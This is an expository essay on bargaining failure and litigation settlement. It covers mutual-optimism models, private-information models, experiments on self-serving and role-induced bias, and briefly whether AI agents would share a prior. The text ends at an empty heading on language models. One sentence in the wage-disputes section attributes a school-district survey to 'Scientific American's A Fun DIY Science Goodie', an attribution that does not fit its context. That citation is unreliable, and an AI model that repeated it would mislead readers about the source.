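Parties without a common prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Gans shows that in the basic settlement model, parties always settle if they share a prior but may not if their priors differ. A model that drops the common prior can still treat bias as the explanation for disagreement. Fey and Ramsay prove that any game between players who share a prior but misread their evidence is equivalent to one in which the players reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa.

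In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) found that whether more optimism leads to more failed negotiations depends on how long the optimism will last. In his model, two people divide a dollar that loses value with every round of delay. Each round, one of them is picked at random to make an offer. Making the offer is an advantage, and each person may overestimate their own chance of being picked.

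Suppose the dollar keeps 60% of its value from one round to the next. If there are only two rounds and each person is certain of making the last offer, each expects to take the whole dollar in the second round, which is worth 60 cents today. A dollar cannot give both of them 60 cents, so they do not agree in the first round. Yildiz notes that the standard settlement model has this two-period form.

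Now suppose there are four rounds, and each person is certain of making every remaining offer. They will not agree in the third round, because each expects to take the whole dollar in the fourth. In the second round, both know that refusing means waiting two more rounds, when even the whole dollar would be worth only 36 cents to them now. Whoever makes the offer can therefore give the other person 36 cents and keep 64. In the first round, each expects to get those 64 cents in the second, but the delay makes them worth only about 38 cents. Since this is less than half of today's dollar, they agree immediately. They are as optimistic as before, but each knows that the other's stubbornness will leave little to win in the near future.

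This result applies to optimism about shares in a later agreement. Yildiz notes that parties who are optimistic about an outside option, such as a trial, may wait for it, however stubborn the other side is. A deadline can also bring the delay back. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) shows that optimism about future bargaining power can delay agreement until just before the deadline.

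The parties may also expect to learn something. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004), each side thinks it is worth waiting because it expects coming events to prove it right and change the other side's mind. For example, a buyer who wants a friend's used car might let the friend look for other buyers first, expecting the search to lower the price the friend hopes to get.

Suppose in this model that one party gives itself a 50% chance of making any particular offer, while the other puts the first party's chance at 25%. Their combined optimism is the 25-point gap between these estimates. Each holds its view about as firmly as if it rested on four past observations, and each round of delay reduces the total they are dividing by 1%. They refuse to agree for five rounds, losing about 5% of the total, and settle in the sixth with their views still 11 points apart. They wait at first because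 each expects to change the other's mind soon enough to justify the delay, and they settle once both are learning too slowly for that. If both had started with views ten times as firm, they would have agreed at once.

### Trials caused by private information

The main rival explanation is private information, which can make bargaining fail even when both sides are unbiased and share the same priors. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100 and a trial would cost each side $10. The defendant knows whether the plaintiff's chance of winning is 20% or 80%. The plaintiff knows only that the two are equally likely, and makes one final demand.

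The defendant will pay up to $30 if the claim is weak and up to $90 if it is strong. The defendant therefore always accepts a demand for $30, but accepts a demand for $90 only if the claim is strong. If the claim is weak, a demand for $90 leads to trial, where the plaintiff wins $20 on average but spends $10 on costs. Demanding $90 therefore yields $90 half the time and $10 the other half, or $50 on average. The plaintiff does better by demanding $90, although this sends half of all cases to trial. It would demand $30 only if it thought the claim was at least 75% likely to be weak.

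In a weak case, the plaintiff gives itself a 50% chance of winning and the defendant gives itself 80%. Their estimates add up to 130%, but each side is right given what it knows. The plaintiff then learns from the refusal that its chance is only 20%. At that point both sides would be better off settling for $20, and the trial goes ahead only because the demand was final. If the defendant expected a second, lower demand, it would have a reason to refuse $90 even when the claim was strong.

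Private information can cause a trial even when the two estimates leave room for a deal. If a trial costs each side $18 instead of $10, the plaintiff would accept $32 rather than go to trial, and the defendant would pay $38 even when the plaintiff's case is weak. A demand for $38 would always succeed, but a demand for $98 yields $50 on average, so the plaintiff demands $98 and half the cases still go to trial.

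Lucian Bebchuk analysed this kind of bargaining in 1984, with the less informed side making a single offer. In the model that Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, the informed side makes the demand. Suppose only the plaintiff knows whether the claim is weak or strong. If the defendant always agreed to pay $90, every plaintiff would ask for it. The defendant can discourage plaintiffs with weak claims from asking for $90 by agreeing to it no more than a quarter of the time, because they then do at least as well by asking for $30. Plaintiffs with strong claims still ask for $90, and at least three quarters of them end up in court.

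Better bargaining rules would not fix this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. They proved in 1983 that if it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when it would, unless an outsider subsidises it. The first version of the lawsuit, where the defendant is the informed side and a trial costs each side $10, has a similar limit. If every case settled, all defendants would have to pay the same amount, because otherwise those facing strong claims would pretend to face weak ones. But a defendant facing a weak claim will pay no more than $30 and the plaintiff expects $40 from a trial, so no single payment is acceptable to both.

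### Telling the two explanations apart

Trial win rates can help distinguish private information on one side from mutual optimism. In the example, plaintiffs win 20% of trials when the defendant is the informed side, because only weak claims are tried, and 80% when the plaintiff is informed, because only strong claims are tried. Optimism on both sides does not by itself favour either party. But win rates cannot settle the question alone, because unequal stakes can also skew them.

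The parties' own estimates are more informative, as long as researchers collect them before anyone knows which cases will settle. If private information is the only problem, each side's estimates should be right on average across all disputes. The plaintiff's 50% estimate in the example is right on average because half of its claims are weak and half are strong. The same estimate would look 30 points too high if researchers compared it only with cases that went to trial.

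Researchers can also show both sides the same evidence, which should close a gap caused by private information but may leave one caused by bias or different priors. An experiment can go further by giving everyone the same case file and assigning the roles at random. Nobody then has private information about the case, and people's existing beliefs should be spread evenly between the two sides. If plaintiffs still rate their chances higher than defendants rate the plaintiffs' chances, the role itself must have changed their predictions.

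The timing of agreement can also help distinguish bias from private information. In Yildiz's model of waiting to persuade, both sides know from the start that they will not agree before a certain date. In the usual models of private information, delay is possible, but some pairs agree immediately. Real negotiations may be harder to classify, since the parties can be biased and also have private information.

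Some evidence suggests that optimism does not fully explain bargaining failure. Yildiz (2010) cites Henry Farber and Max Bazerman's study of arbitration, where a third party decides the terms if the two sides cannot agree. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can choose any terms, while in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must pick one side's last offer. More cases settle under the final-offer system, and Farber and Bazerman argued that excessive optimism cannot explain this difference.

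### Would capable AI systems share a prior?

Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data, are closer to sharing a common prior than most pairs of people. If they also had the same evidence and could exchange honest estimates, they would have little excuse to disagree under Aumann's reasoning. But they would have to know that they shared a prior, and an agent usually cannot check which model is on the other side or what instructions it has. A copy told to represent the plaintiff may also read the evidence differently from one told to represent the defendant. Smolin and Wilder found that repeated runs of one model can differ too.

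The argument for a common prior between systems from different developers is that, as the systems become better forecasters, their estimates of the same event should move closer to the truth and therefore to each other. This argument is most convincing for events that happen often enough to provide feedback, such as routine claims in a busy court. It is weaker for an unusual case, where forecasters with equally good records could still reach different conclusions.

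Agreeing about the facts would not be enough either, because each agent also needs to predict how the other will bargain. Baumann lists incompatible models and beliefs among the challenges for cooperation between artificial agents. Learning may help. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who meet repeatedly can learn to predict each other's behaviour, if their initial beliefs do not rule out what the others will do. But an agent's record in small, routine deals may be a poor guide to how it will act in a single negotiation with far more at stake, especially if it has since changed its view of how others behave.

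An agent may even have a reason not to inspect the other's bargaining strategy before choosing its own. Inspecting it would help the agent avoid making incompatible demands, but the other agent could exploit this by demanding more from any agent that looks first. Choosing without looking might then bring a better deal, at the risk of getting none.

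## What did the experiments on self-serving bias find?

In the early 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors began running experiments in which they randomly assigned people to the two sides of a legal dispute and gave both sides the same case file. People predicted verdicts more favourable to their own side, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, considers laboratory experiments a valuable way to study settlement talks, partly because real talks usually take place in private.

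### The Texas accident case

The experiments used a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Babcock reported the first experiment in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure the group used two years later.

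Each participant played either the plaintiff or the defendant and read 27 pages of testimony from the case. Both sides knew that they had the same pages, and that a Texas judge had also read them and decided how much to award. Before bargaining, each participant wrote down a best guess of the judge's award and the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

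The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Every five minutes the two sides exchanged sealed offers, and if the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Each of the first five exchanges that failed cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If the sixth also failed, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560. After fees, the plaintiff was left with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. If they had settled for the same sum in the first exchange, the plaintiff would have had $3.06 and the defendant $6.94.

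In the 1993 experiment, 160 undergraduates and law students played either plaintiff or defendant. Plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953, about $8,400 too high, while defendants predicted $24,426, about $6,100 too low. Their ideas of a fair settlement were further apart, at $37,028 for plaintiffs and $19,318 for defendants. Roles were assigned at random, so random errors of the kind Priest and Klein assumed would have left the two groups' averages close together.

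The difference between the two predictions corresponds to the belief gap in the settlement condition, but it is measured in money rather than probability. Loewenstein and his co-authors found that it strongly predicted impasse. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not.

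Part of that contrast comes from a treatment in which 23 of the pairs first listed the weaknesses of their own cases. Only one of those pairs failed to settle. Among the other 26 pairs, the average difference was $21,783 and nine failed to settle. These 26 lost about $27,300 per pair in legal fees, nearly as much as the judge's award.

A correlation between predictions and impasse does not prove that one caused the other. A combative temperament, for example, could lead a plaintiff both to expect a large award and to refuse to compromise.

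### Learning the role before or after reading the file

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) tested whether the bias itself caused impasse by varying when people learned which side they were on.

| Step | Role first | Role last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn the role | Read the file |
| 2 | Read the file | Predict the award and name a fair settlement |
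| 3 | Predict the award and name a fair settlement | Learn the role |
| 4 | Bargain | Bargain |

Pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them last. The failure rates usually quoted are about 28% and 6%, respectively. Autor notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis controls for what people predicted and considered fair. This suggests that the timing affected settlement by changing those judgments.

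Bluffing is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Everyone knew their role by the time they exchanged offers, so plaintiffs in both groups had the same reason to exaggerate their claims and hold out for more. Combative people should also have been about equally common in both groups, and nobody had private information about the case. The groups differed in whether people knew their role when they read the case. Someone who already knows they are the plaintiff can dwell on whatever counts against the driver, while someone without a role has no reason to favour either party.

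Someone who inflates a figure as a bluff can give way in the last exchange, but someone who sincerely expects a large award has no reason to. Landeo describes a model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino that adds self-serving bias to Bebchuk's account of private information. In this model, the bias commits the party receiving an offer to hold out for better terms, which makes impasse more likely.

In the timing experiment, people who learned their roles last had also written down a neutral estimate before they bargained. That estimate may have kept them moderate, in addition to any effect of reading the file before they knew their roles. A third group that read the file, learned its role and then made a prediction would help to separate the two effects.

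The size of the effect is also uncertain, though its direction is better established. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who learned their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than the 22-point difference in impasse rates found in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, even though their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They attribute the Bayesian result to the small size of the effect. When the analysis compares no effect with an effect as large as the original, data from a small but real effect can fit the hypothesis of no effect better.

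### How people weighed the arguments

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that each side in the 1993 experiment remembered more arguments in its own favour and believed that a judge or jury would find them superior. In the 1995 experiment, participants bargained and then rated how important a judge would consider each of 16 arguments, eight for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant. Hippel and Hoeppner found that biased weighting of the arguments accounted for the whole effect of role timing on settlement in their data. In a review of their own experiments, Babcock and colleagues also trace the bias to selective evaluation of information.

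The 1995 participants rated the arguments only after bargaining, and someone who spends half an hour pressing an argument may come to think more highly of it. Their ratings are therefore weaker evidence about what happened while they read. The predictions avoid this problem because participants made them before any offers.

In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2013), Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner studied a similar bias in a simulated criminal case. Participants took the role of prosecutor or defence counsel and predicted the court's ruling. The bias persisted even when they made the prediction after their role had ended, when they had nothing to gain from favouring their former side and could earn a substantial sum for accuracy. Engel and Glöckner explain the bias by arguing that people distort information until it fits the conclusion they favour. This distortion can outlast the motive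 that produced it, so asking people to be neutral after they have read the evidence may be too late.

### Simulated strikes

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), published a year before the first Texas paper, found a similar bias in disputes that involved no court. In the first experiment, 21 pairs of business students negotiated wages at a small steel company, with one student representing the union and the other management. Both read the same five-page case and then exchanged written offers without speaking. Each exchange counted as a day, and a strike began after two days without a deal. The strike's costs to both sides rose faster the longer it lasted. If it lasted 20 days, management's last offer became the wage.

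Before negotiating, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. Their grades depended on the deal they reached, not on this answer. Students in the union role named $10.61 on average, and those in the management role named $10.46. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average and were about 1.4 days longer for each extra 10 cents of disagreement about the fair wage. This disagreement explained about a quarter of the variation in strike length.

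The two sides' average fair wages differed by 15 cents, which was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A seven-day strike cost the union $595,000, about as much as it would have gained by getting its idea of a fair wage instead of management's. The same strike cost management $1,435,000, nearly twice what it would have saved by paying its own idea of a fair wage instead of the union's.

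Thompson and Loewenstein expected complicated disputes to produce more bias because they offer more than one plausible standard of fairness. They describe an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets that determined each person's chance of winning a prize. One could win $20 and the other only $5. The person with the larger prize argued for an equal split, while the person with the smaller prize wanted 80 tickets, which would have made their expected winnings equal. Pairs more often failed to agree when the person with the smaller prize knew both prizes and so had a reason to consider an equal split unfair.

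To test the effect of complexity, Thompson and Loewenstein had 90 pairs negotiate a teachers' salary between $24,000 and $26,000. All the negotiators could see what each salary and each day of strike was worth to both sides. Some pairs also received background on the dispute, covering topics such as larger classes and the school board's payments towards teachers' tuition. Separate readers had rated this material as favouring neither side.

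On average, teachers who had the background considered a salary of $25,273 fair, compared with $25,122 for teachers without it. The background did not significantly change the board's view. Pairs with the background were less likely to settle on the obvious compromise of $25,000 (22%, against 43% of pairs without it), but the background did not directly lengthen strikes. Thompson and Loewenstein warn that giving negotiators more information can inflame a dispute. Their results support this for disagreement about fairness, but less clearly for the time it takes to settle.

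Unequal strike costs had a mixed effect on the gap between the two sides' views of a fair salary. The gap was $217 when a strike cost both sides the same, $404 when it cost the board more, and $164 when it cost the teachers more.

The results also depended on when negotiators were asked what was fair. Pairs asked before negotiating gave answers $355 apart, and pairs with larger gaps had longer strikes (a correlation of 0.50). Pairs asked afterwards gave answers only $170 apart, and the gap had almost no relation to strike length. Negotiators may come to see the deal they reached as fair, so a researcher who asks only at the end could miss much of the bias.

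The strike participants remembered more facts that supported their own side (4.2 on average, against 3.5 for the other side), but they rated the facts on both sides as equally important. The Texas participants, by contrast, gave more weight to their own arguments. The two results may be compatible, because the Texas participants rated a fixed list, while the strike participants rated only the facts they had remembered. A strike participant who dismissed an awkward fact while reading might have forgotten it by the end and so never rated it. Thompson and Loewenstein acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

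### Is the problem the prediction or the sense of fairness?

A biased prediction and a biased sense of fairness can both prevent a settlement, but only the first is a case of mutual optimism. A plaintiff with an inflated idea of what is fair may refuse an offer even if they expect to do worse in court. An AI agent that cares only about its principal's payoff would have no reason to refuse such an offer, but it could still overestimate what the court would award.

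The strike experiments show that disagreement about fairness can delay a deal even when there is no verdict to predict. Gächter and Riedl reached a similar conclusion in an experiment that tracked what people felt entitled to as they bargained. These feelings affected opening offers, concessions, how long the talks lasted and whether they ended in agreement.

The legal fees in the Texas experiments suggest that biased predictions were not the only problem there either. At the start, going all the way to the judge would cost a pair $50,000 in fees. If both people cared only about their expected payoff, they would have room to settle unless their predictions were more than $50,000 apart. Even the pairs that never settled in the 1997 experiment were on average $41,800 apart, so most of them probably had room for a deal at first.

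The savings from settling fell by $10,000 with each failed exchange. None were left by the last exchange, so even a small difference between optimistic predictions could rule out a deal. Optimism can therefore explain why a pair failed to settle at the end, but it does not fully explain why they did not settle earlier. A biased sense of fairness might explain the delay, and so might ordinary haggling, since each side could hope that the other would give way first. Loewenstein and his co-authors concluded in 1993 that their participants seemed to care more about getting what they considered fair than about maximising their expected payoff.

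There is also some evidence that predictions affect settlement separately from ideas of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky asked 468 American law students to predict the award and name a fair settlement in a simulated injury case. Listing the weaknesses of their own side reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their ideas of fairness. The same exercise sharply increased settlement in the 1997 experiment. If it left ideas of fairness unchanged there too, the more accurate predictions must have helped. This comparison is only suggestive because it combines two studies with different participants. The timing experiment cannot separate the two effects, because people who learned their roles last made both judgments before they had a side.

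### Accuracy incentives and student samples

Paying people to be accurate has done little to remove the bias. The $1 bonus in the Texas experiment was small, though it was worth as much to a participant as $10,000 in the settlement. Engel and Glöckner offered €100 for an accurate prediction, and their participants still favoured the side they had represented. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* reports that people's judgments leaned towards the interests of partisans they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. A reward for accuracy encourages people to report their honest estimate, but this does not help if that estimate is already biased.

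Nearly all the participants were students, and the sums were small. The 1997 experiment used 98 business students from Chicago and Pennsylvania and rewarded them with points towards their course grades. Babcock and colleagues report that earlier results had been similar whether participants received points or money. Stark and Milyavsky found that the bias was stronger in students with a high "need for closure", a preference for any clear answer over ambiguity.

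Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience protects professional negotiators from the bias. A litigant might have to lose many cases before suspecting their own judgment instead of the judge's. The group's studies of trial lawyers and of negotiators for teachers' unions suggest that experienced people can have the same bias. Knowing about the bias may not help either. When the group told participants about it in an earlier experiment, people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

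The experiments also left out some reasons real lawsuits fail to settle. For example, a company that expects many similar claims may refuse to settle one, even if it predicts the award correctly, because it wants to avoid setting a precedent.

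## Does the bias appear in lawyers and in real disputes?

Studies of law students and practising lawyers suggest that training lawyers to see both sides of a question does not remove role-induced bias, although the bias in their predictions is often too small to rule out a settlement by itself. Most people who go to court negotiate through lawyers, so if training did remove the bias, the accident experiments would be a poor guide to real lawsuits.

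### Law students as advocates

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, measured the bias among 391 students at two top-ten American law schools. In a class exercise, groups of three argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, *U.S. v. Newman*. One student represented the government, which wanted to restore a conviction that a lower court had overturned. Another represented Newman, and the third played a justice. In five of the six semesters, students learned their roles in class, read about 1,200 words on the case for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for 10 minutes. Students then answered an anonymous survey about who would win and how certain they were.

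About 50% of the students playing the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of those playing Newman's lawyers and 40% of the justices. The 30-point difference between the two sides appeared within about 40 minutes of the students learning their roles. It was no larger (29 points) in the semester when students had known their roles for five days.

The belief gap was probably smaller than 30 points, because that figure is based on how many students predicted a win, not how likely they thought a win was. Students were about 72% certain of their predictions on average. If certainty was similar on both sides, the government's lawyers gave the government about a 50% chance and Newman's lawyers gave it about 37%, a gap of roughly 13 points. Spamann also points out that the comparison cannot show who was biased. Only one side may have been biased, and the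 result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

In the last two semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The difference between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among other students who had learned their roles in class. The 26-point figure comes from only 51 advocates, so the reminder may still reduce the difference substantially. It seemed to make advocates on both sides more likely to predict a government win, but a shift in the same direction does little to bring their predictions closer together.

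The students made their predictions after arguing the case, and the arguing may have added to the bias. Real lawyers usually must advise a client before they argue in court. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin had earlier found a similar bias among students at the end of a moot court competition, but those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. Spamann's experiment shows that the bias can develop much faster.

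Stark and Milyavsky found a weaker bias when law students predicted how much money would be awarded. They used the Texas accident file but raised all the sums by half, so the plaintiff claimed $150,000. The students acted as lawyers rather than as the parties, and the most accurate could win up to $100. Among students who were not asked to list their case's weaknesses, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an average award of $51,500 and the defendant's lawyers $43,300. The difference is only about 5% of the claim, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.07). The two sides' estimates of a fair settlement differed by $16,351, about twice as much.

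Relative to the spread of answers, the bias in predictions was a little over half as large as in the 1993 experiment, while the bias in ideas of fairness was about the same size. Acting for a client may have made the students more detached, and the larger prizes may have made them more careful. But they also did the exercise online and unsupervised, which could have made their answers noisier.

### Practising lawyers

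Lawyers with real cases are also too confident. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked lawyers to name the minimum result they wanted in a pending case and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Even those with more than ten years' experience overestimated their success by 9% on average. Their estimates were also poorly calibrated. They ranged from about 20% to 90%, but at most levels of confidence the lawyers reached their goal around half the time.

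These results do not show that representing a client caused the overconfidence. Eigen and Listokin note that lawyers choose which side to work for, so a lawyer who already believes in a claim may be more likely to take it. The lawyers also set their own goals, so one who aims too high will look overconfident even with a sensible view of the most likely verdict.

Kiser and colleagues studied California cases that had failed to settle. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the rate at which parties in these cases turned down offers better than the trial result did not depend on how long a lawyer had practised or on the ranking of their law school. But if experienced lawyers are better at settling the easy cases, comparing only cases that failed to settle could hide that skill.

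### Why taking a side changes a prediction

One explanation for the bias is *motivated reasoning*, in which people judge evidence in a way that supports what they want to believe. A plaintiff's lawyer who wants to win, for example, finds reasons to dismiss a damaging witness. Another is *coherence-based reasoning*, in which people make conflicting evidence fit together. Someone who begins to favour one account of an accident gives more weight to evidence that fits it and less to evidence that does not, until the evidence as a whole seems to support that account clearly. On this explanation, a lawyer's role only has to make them favour one account at the start for the bias to follow.

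Engel and Glöckner favour the second explanation because the bias in their simulated criminal case persisted after participants left the role. Spamann uses the term "role-induced bias" for the same reason. However, this does not rule out motivated reasoning at an earlier stage. A lawyer who dismisses a witness out of a desire to win may still remember that witness as unreliable a week later.

A better test would remove the desire to win before people read the evidence. For example, researchers could ask people to summarise one side's case but pay them only for an accurate prediction. If they still favoured that side, a desire to win would probably not be the cause.

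Stark and Milyavsky found that the bias in students' predictions of the award was statistically significant only for the 14% with the strongest need for closure. This fits coherence-based reasoning fairly well, because the most biased students wanted a clear answer rather than a particular one.

Spamann argues that it makes little practical difference whether the bias comes from motivated or coherence-based reasoning, since either will mislead a lawyer working on a case. The cause matters more for deciding who or what could have the bias. Coherence-based reasoning, unlike motivated reasoning, does not require a preference about the outcome, so it could in principle affect a program with no stake in the case.

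### Wage disputes

Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, looked for self-serving judgments among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In their wage negotiations, both sides cite pay in comparable districts but can disagree about which districts are comparable. The researchers wrote to union leaders and school board presidents across the state and asked them to list the nearby districts most like their own, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

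*Choosing the Wrong Pond* found support for both predictions. Unions listed districts with higher salaries than school boards did, and strikes were more common where the salaries on the two lists were further apart.

Autor lists several reasons for caution about this survey. The negotiators may have answered strategically, naming the districts they planned to cite in the talks even if they knew others were more similar. A third factor, such as a bitter relationship between a union and a board, could also explain the link by producing both one-sided lists and more strikes. Even sincere lists would show disagreement about fair pay, not mutual optimism.

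Evidence from arbitration is closer to mutual optimism, because the parties must predict a third party's decision. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied 18 years of final-offer arbitration over the pay of police officers and firefighters in New Jersey. Unions and employers who prepared their own offers did worse than those who hired experts. The experts could have helped by persuading the arbitrator or by correcting their clients' overconfidence.

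Ashenfelter and Dahl conclude that experts may well have played an important part in moderating clients' self-serving biases in the early years. Later, nearly everyone hired an expert, mainly to influence the arbitrator. These findings are compatible with Spamann's, because a lawyer can be biased towards a client's side and still be more realistic than the client. But the arbitration records contain offers and decisions, not the parties' private predictions, so the evidence of bias is indirect.

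### What malpractice settlements imply about beliefs

Researchers can also estimate beliefs from the settlements that parties accept. Merlo and Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, did this with medical malpractice lawsuits in Florida, where the law requires a settlement conference before a trial. They found that when injuries were more severe, patients were more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic, and the two sides' combined optimism was lower.

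*Bargaining with Optimism* (Merlo and Tang, 2016), an earlier version, sets out the method. At the conference, the doctor makes one offer, equal to what the patient thinks waiting for a trial is worth. A settlement that is large compared with court awards in similar cases therefore implies that the patient was confident. The two sides fail to settle if the belief gap multiplied by the possible award exceeds the doctor's cost of continuing to trial. This is the settlement condition when only the doctor has trial costs.

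About 82% of the 8,765 lawsuits in the 2016 version ended in a settlement. For the least serious injuries, patients put their chance of winning at 46% on average and doctors put it at 42%. When a patient had died, the plaintiff's side put the chance at 91% and the doctor's side at 88%. Both sides' estimates rose sharply together as injuries became more severe, and the average belief gap was 2 to 5 percentage points at every level of severity.

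Even these small gaps are not clear evidence of optimism. The 2016 model assumes that the two sides' estimates of their own success never add up to less than 100%, so the average gap had to be positive. It also assumes that the doctor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If patients can bargain for some of the legal costs that the doctor saves by settling, the method will count their bargaining power as confidence. Estimates of around 90% are also hard to reconcile with the data, which contain 1,161 court decisions but only 251 awards of compensation, even though cases that reach court are not typical.

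The malpractice data also show that both sides can make the same mistake. Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019) reports that patients thought they were more likely to win against a doctor with board certification, a specialist qualification. Certified doctors were also more pessimistic than uncertified ones, but patients were actually more likely to win against uncertified doctors. When both sides overrate a patient's chances in this way, the settlement may be too high, but it is no harder to reach.

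### Bias, chance or private information?

The Priest–Klein model shows that disagreement can lead to trials even when neither side is biased. *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) tested that model against one in which one side has private information. As trials become rare, the plaintiffs' win rate should move towards 0% or 100% if one side has private information, and towards 50% if the disagreement is random.

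The trial data fitted random disagreement about the odds. But Waldfogel found signs of private information earlier in the process, where pretrial rulings tended to favour one side. Those rulings and settlements removed likely winners and likely losers, leaving cases with more balanced odds for trial. The results support disagreement about the odds as an explanation for trials, but not necessarily self-serving bias.

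Final-offer arbitration in Major League Baseball provides similar evidence. According to Colzani and Santos-Pinto, Farmer and colleagues found in 2004 that failures to settle fitted a model of optimism better than a model in which only one side has private information. This comparison does not rule out that players and clubs both had private information.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how settlement varies with uncertainty in a much larger sample of 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from the court record whether each case would end in a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement, and tested it on the most recent fifth. Where the model's predictions were most certain, about a quarter of filings came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at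 low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third where the predictions were least certain.

Clear cases may fail to settle because there is little to bargain over. The most uncertain cases may settle less often because the parties find them hard to predict and disagree about them. Lera and colleagues treat this second explanation as a hypothesis, because their measure of uncertainty partly produces the pattern. Settlement is one of three possible outcomes, so a maximally uncertain forecast gives it a probability of one third. One also cannot tell from the court record what either party believed.

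### Optimism without impasse

Overconfident people often manage to agree. In Colzani and Santos-Pinto's quiz experiment, some overconfident pairs had a larger sum to divide than others. Partners in both groups disagreed by about the same amount over what each deserved. The pairs with the larger sum started further apart but made bigger concessions, and all 22 of them reached a deal. The sum depended on quiz scores, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The pairs were also overconfident about their quiz performance rather than their outside option.

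In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson directly tested how optimism about an uncertain outside option affects bargaining. Participants first made a series of choices between gambles, which measured their attitudes to risk. They then bargained in pairs for 15 rounds, and Dickinson measured what they expected to get if they did not agree. On average, they were optimistic and averse to risk. Optimistic bargainers were significantly more likely to end in a dispute, while risk aversion had no significant effect on the number of disputes.

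Dickinson measured both optimism and risk aversion because their effects can cancel out. Suppose the outside option is an even chance of $100 or $200. A bargainer who is indifferent to risk and has accurate beliefs will accept no less than $150. A bargainer with the same beliefs who dislikes risk might accept as little as $146. But if the risk-averse bargainer thinks the chance of getting $200 is 54%, their minimum returns to about $150. Someone who saw only the offers and refusals could not distinguish this bargainer from the first. Field studies that infer beliefs from settlements have the same problem, so they can miss optimism as well as mistake other things for it.

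Dickinson cites an experiment by Clark and Friesen that found pessimism rather than optimism in some settings, and notes that people tend to give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones. In a lawsuit with a 10% chance of success, this tendency would lead both sides to overestimate the plaintiff's chance, making the plaintiff too hopeful and the defendant too worried. The gap between their beliefs might not change.

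### How much impasse can the bias explain?

No field study shows what share of failed negotiations the bias causes. But we can get a rough idea by combining the average gaps researchers have measured with the earlier illustration, in which a trial costs 30% of the stake and each side's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Where participants predicted an award, the gap in the table is the difference between the two sides' predictions divided by the amount claimed.

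| Source of the estimate | Average gap | Disputes with no settlement range |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 points | 8% |
| Malpractice settlements (Merlo and Tang, 2016) | 2 to 5 points | 10% to 11% |
| Law students predicting an award (Stark and Milyavsky) | 5 points | 12% |
| Law students predicting a ruling (Spamann) | 13 points | 21% |
| The 1993 accident experiment | 15 points | 23% |

On these assumptions, bias causes between about a fifth and two thirds of the disputes that have no settlement range, and random error causes the rest. If the two sides tend to make the same errors, fewer disputes lack a settlement range, but bias causes a larger share of those that do. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a bias as large as the one in Spamann's experiment raises the failure rate from 2% to 13%.

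The bias probably explains a smaller share of real impasses than of the failures in this calculation, because the calculation leaves out private information, bluffing and disputes over principle. It also leaves out disagreement about fairness, where Stark and Milyavsky found the larger bias.

The average gaps in the table are all well below 30 points, so bias of this size usually prevents a settlement only when random error adds to it. Bias alone can prevent one when settling would save little. For example, if the remaining costs are 4% of the stake, a gap of 5 points is enough.

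## Are language models overconfident about the side they are given?

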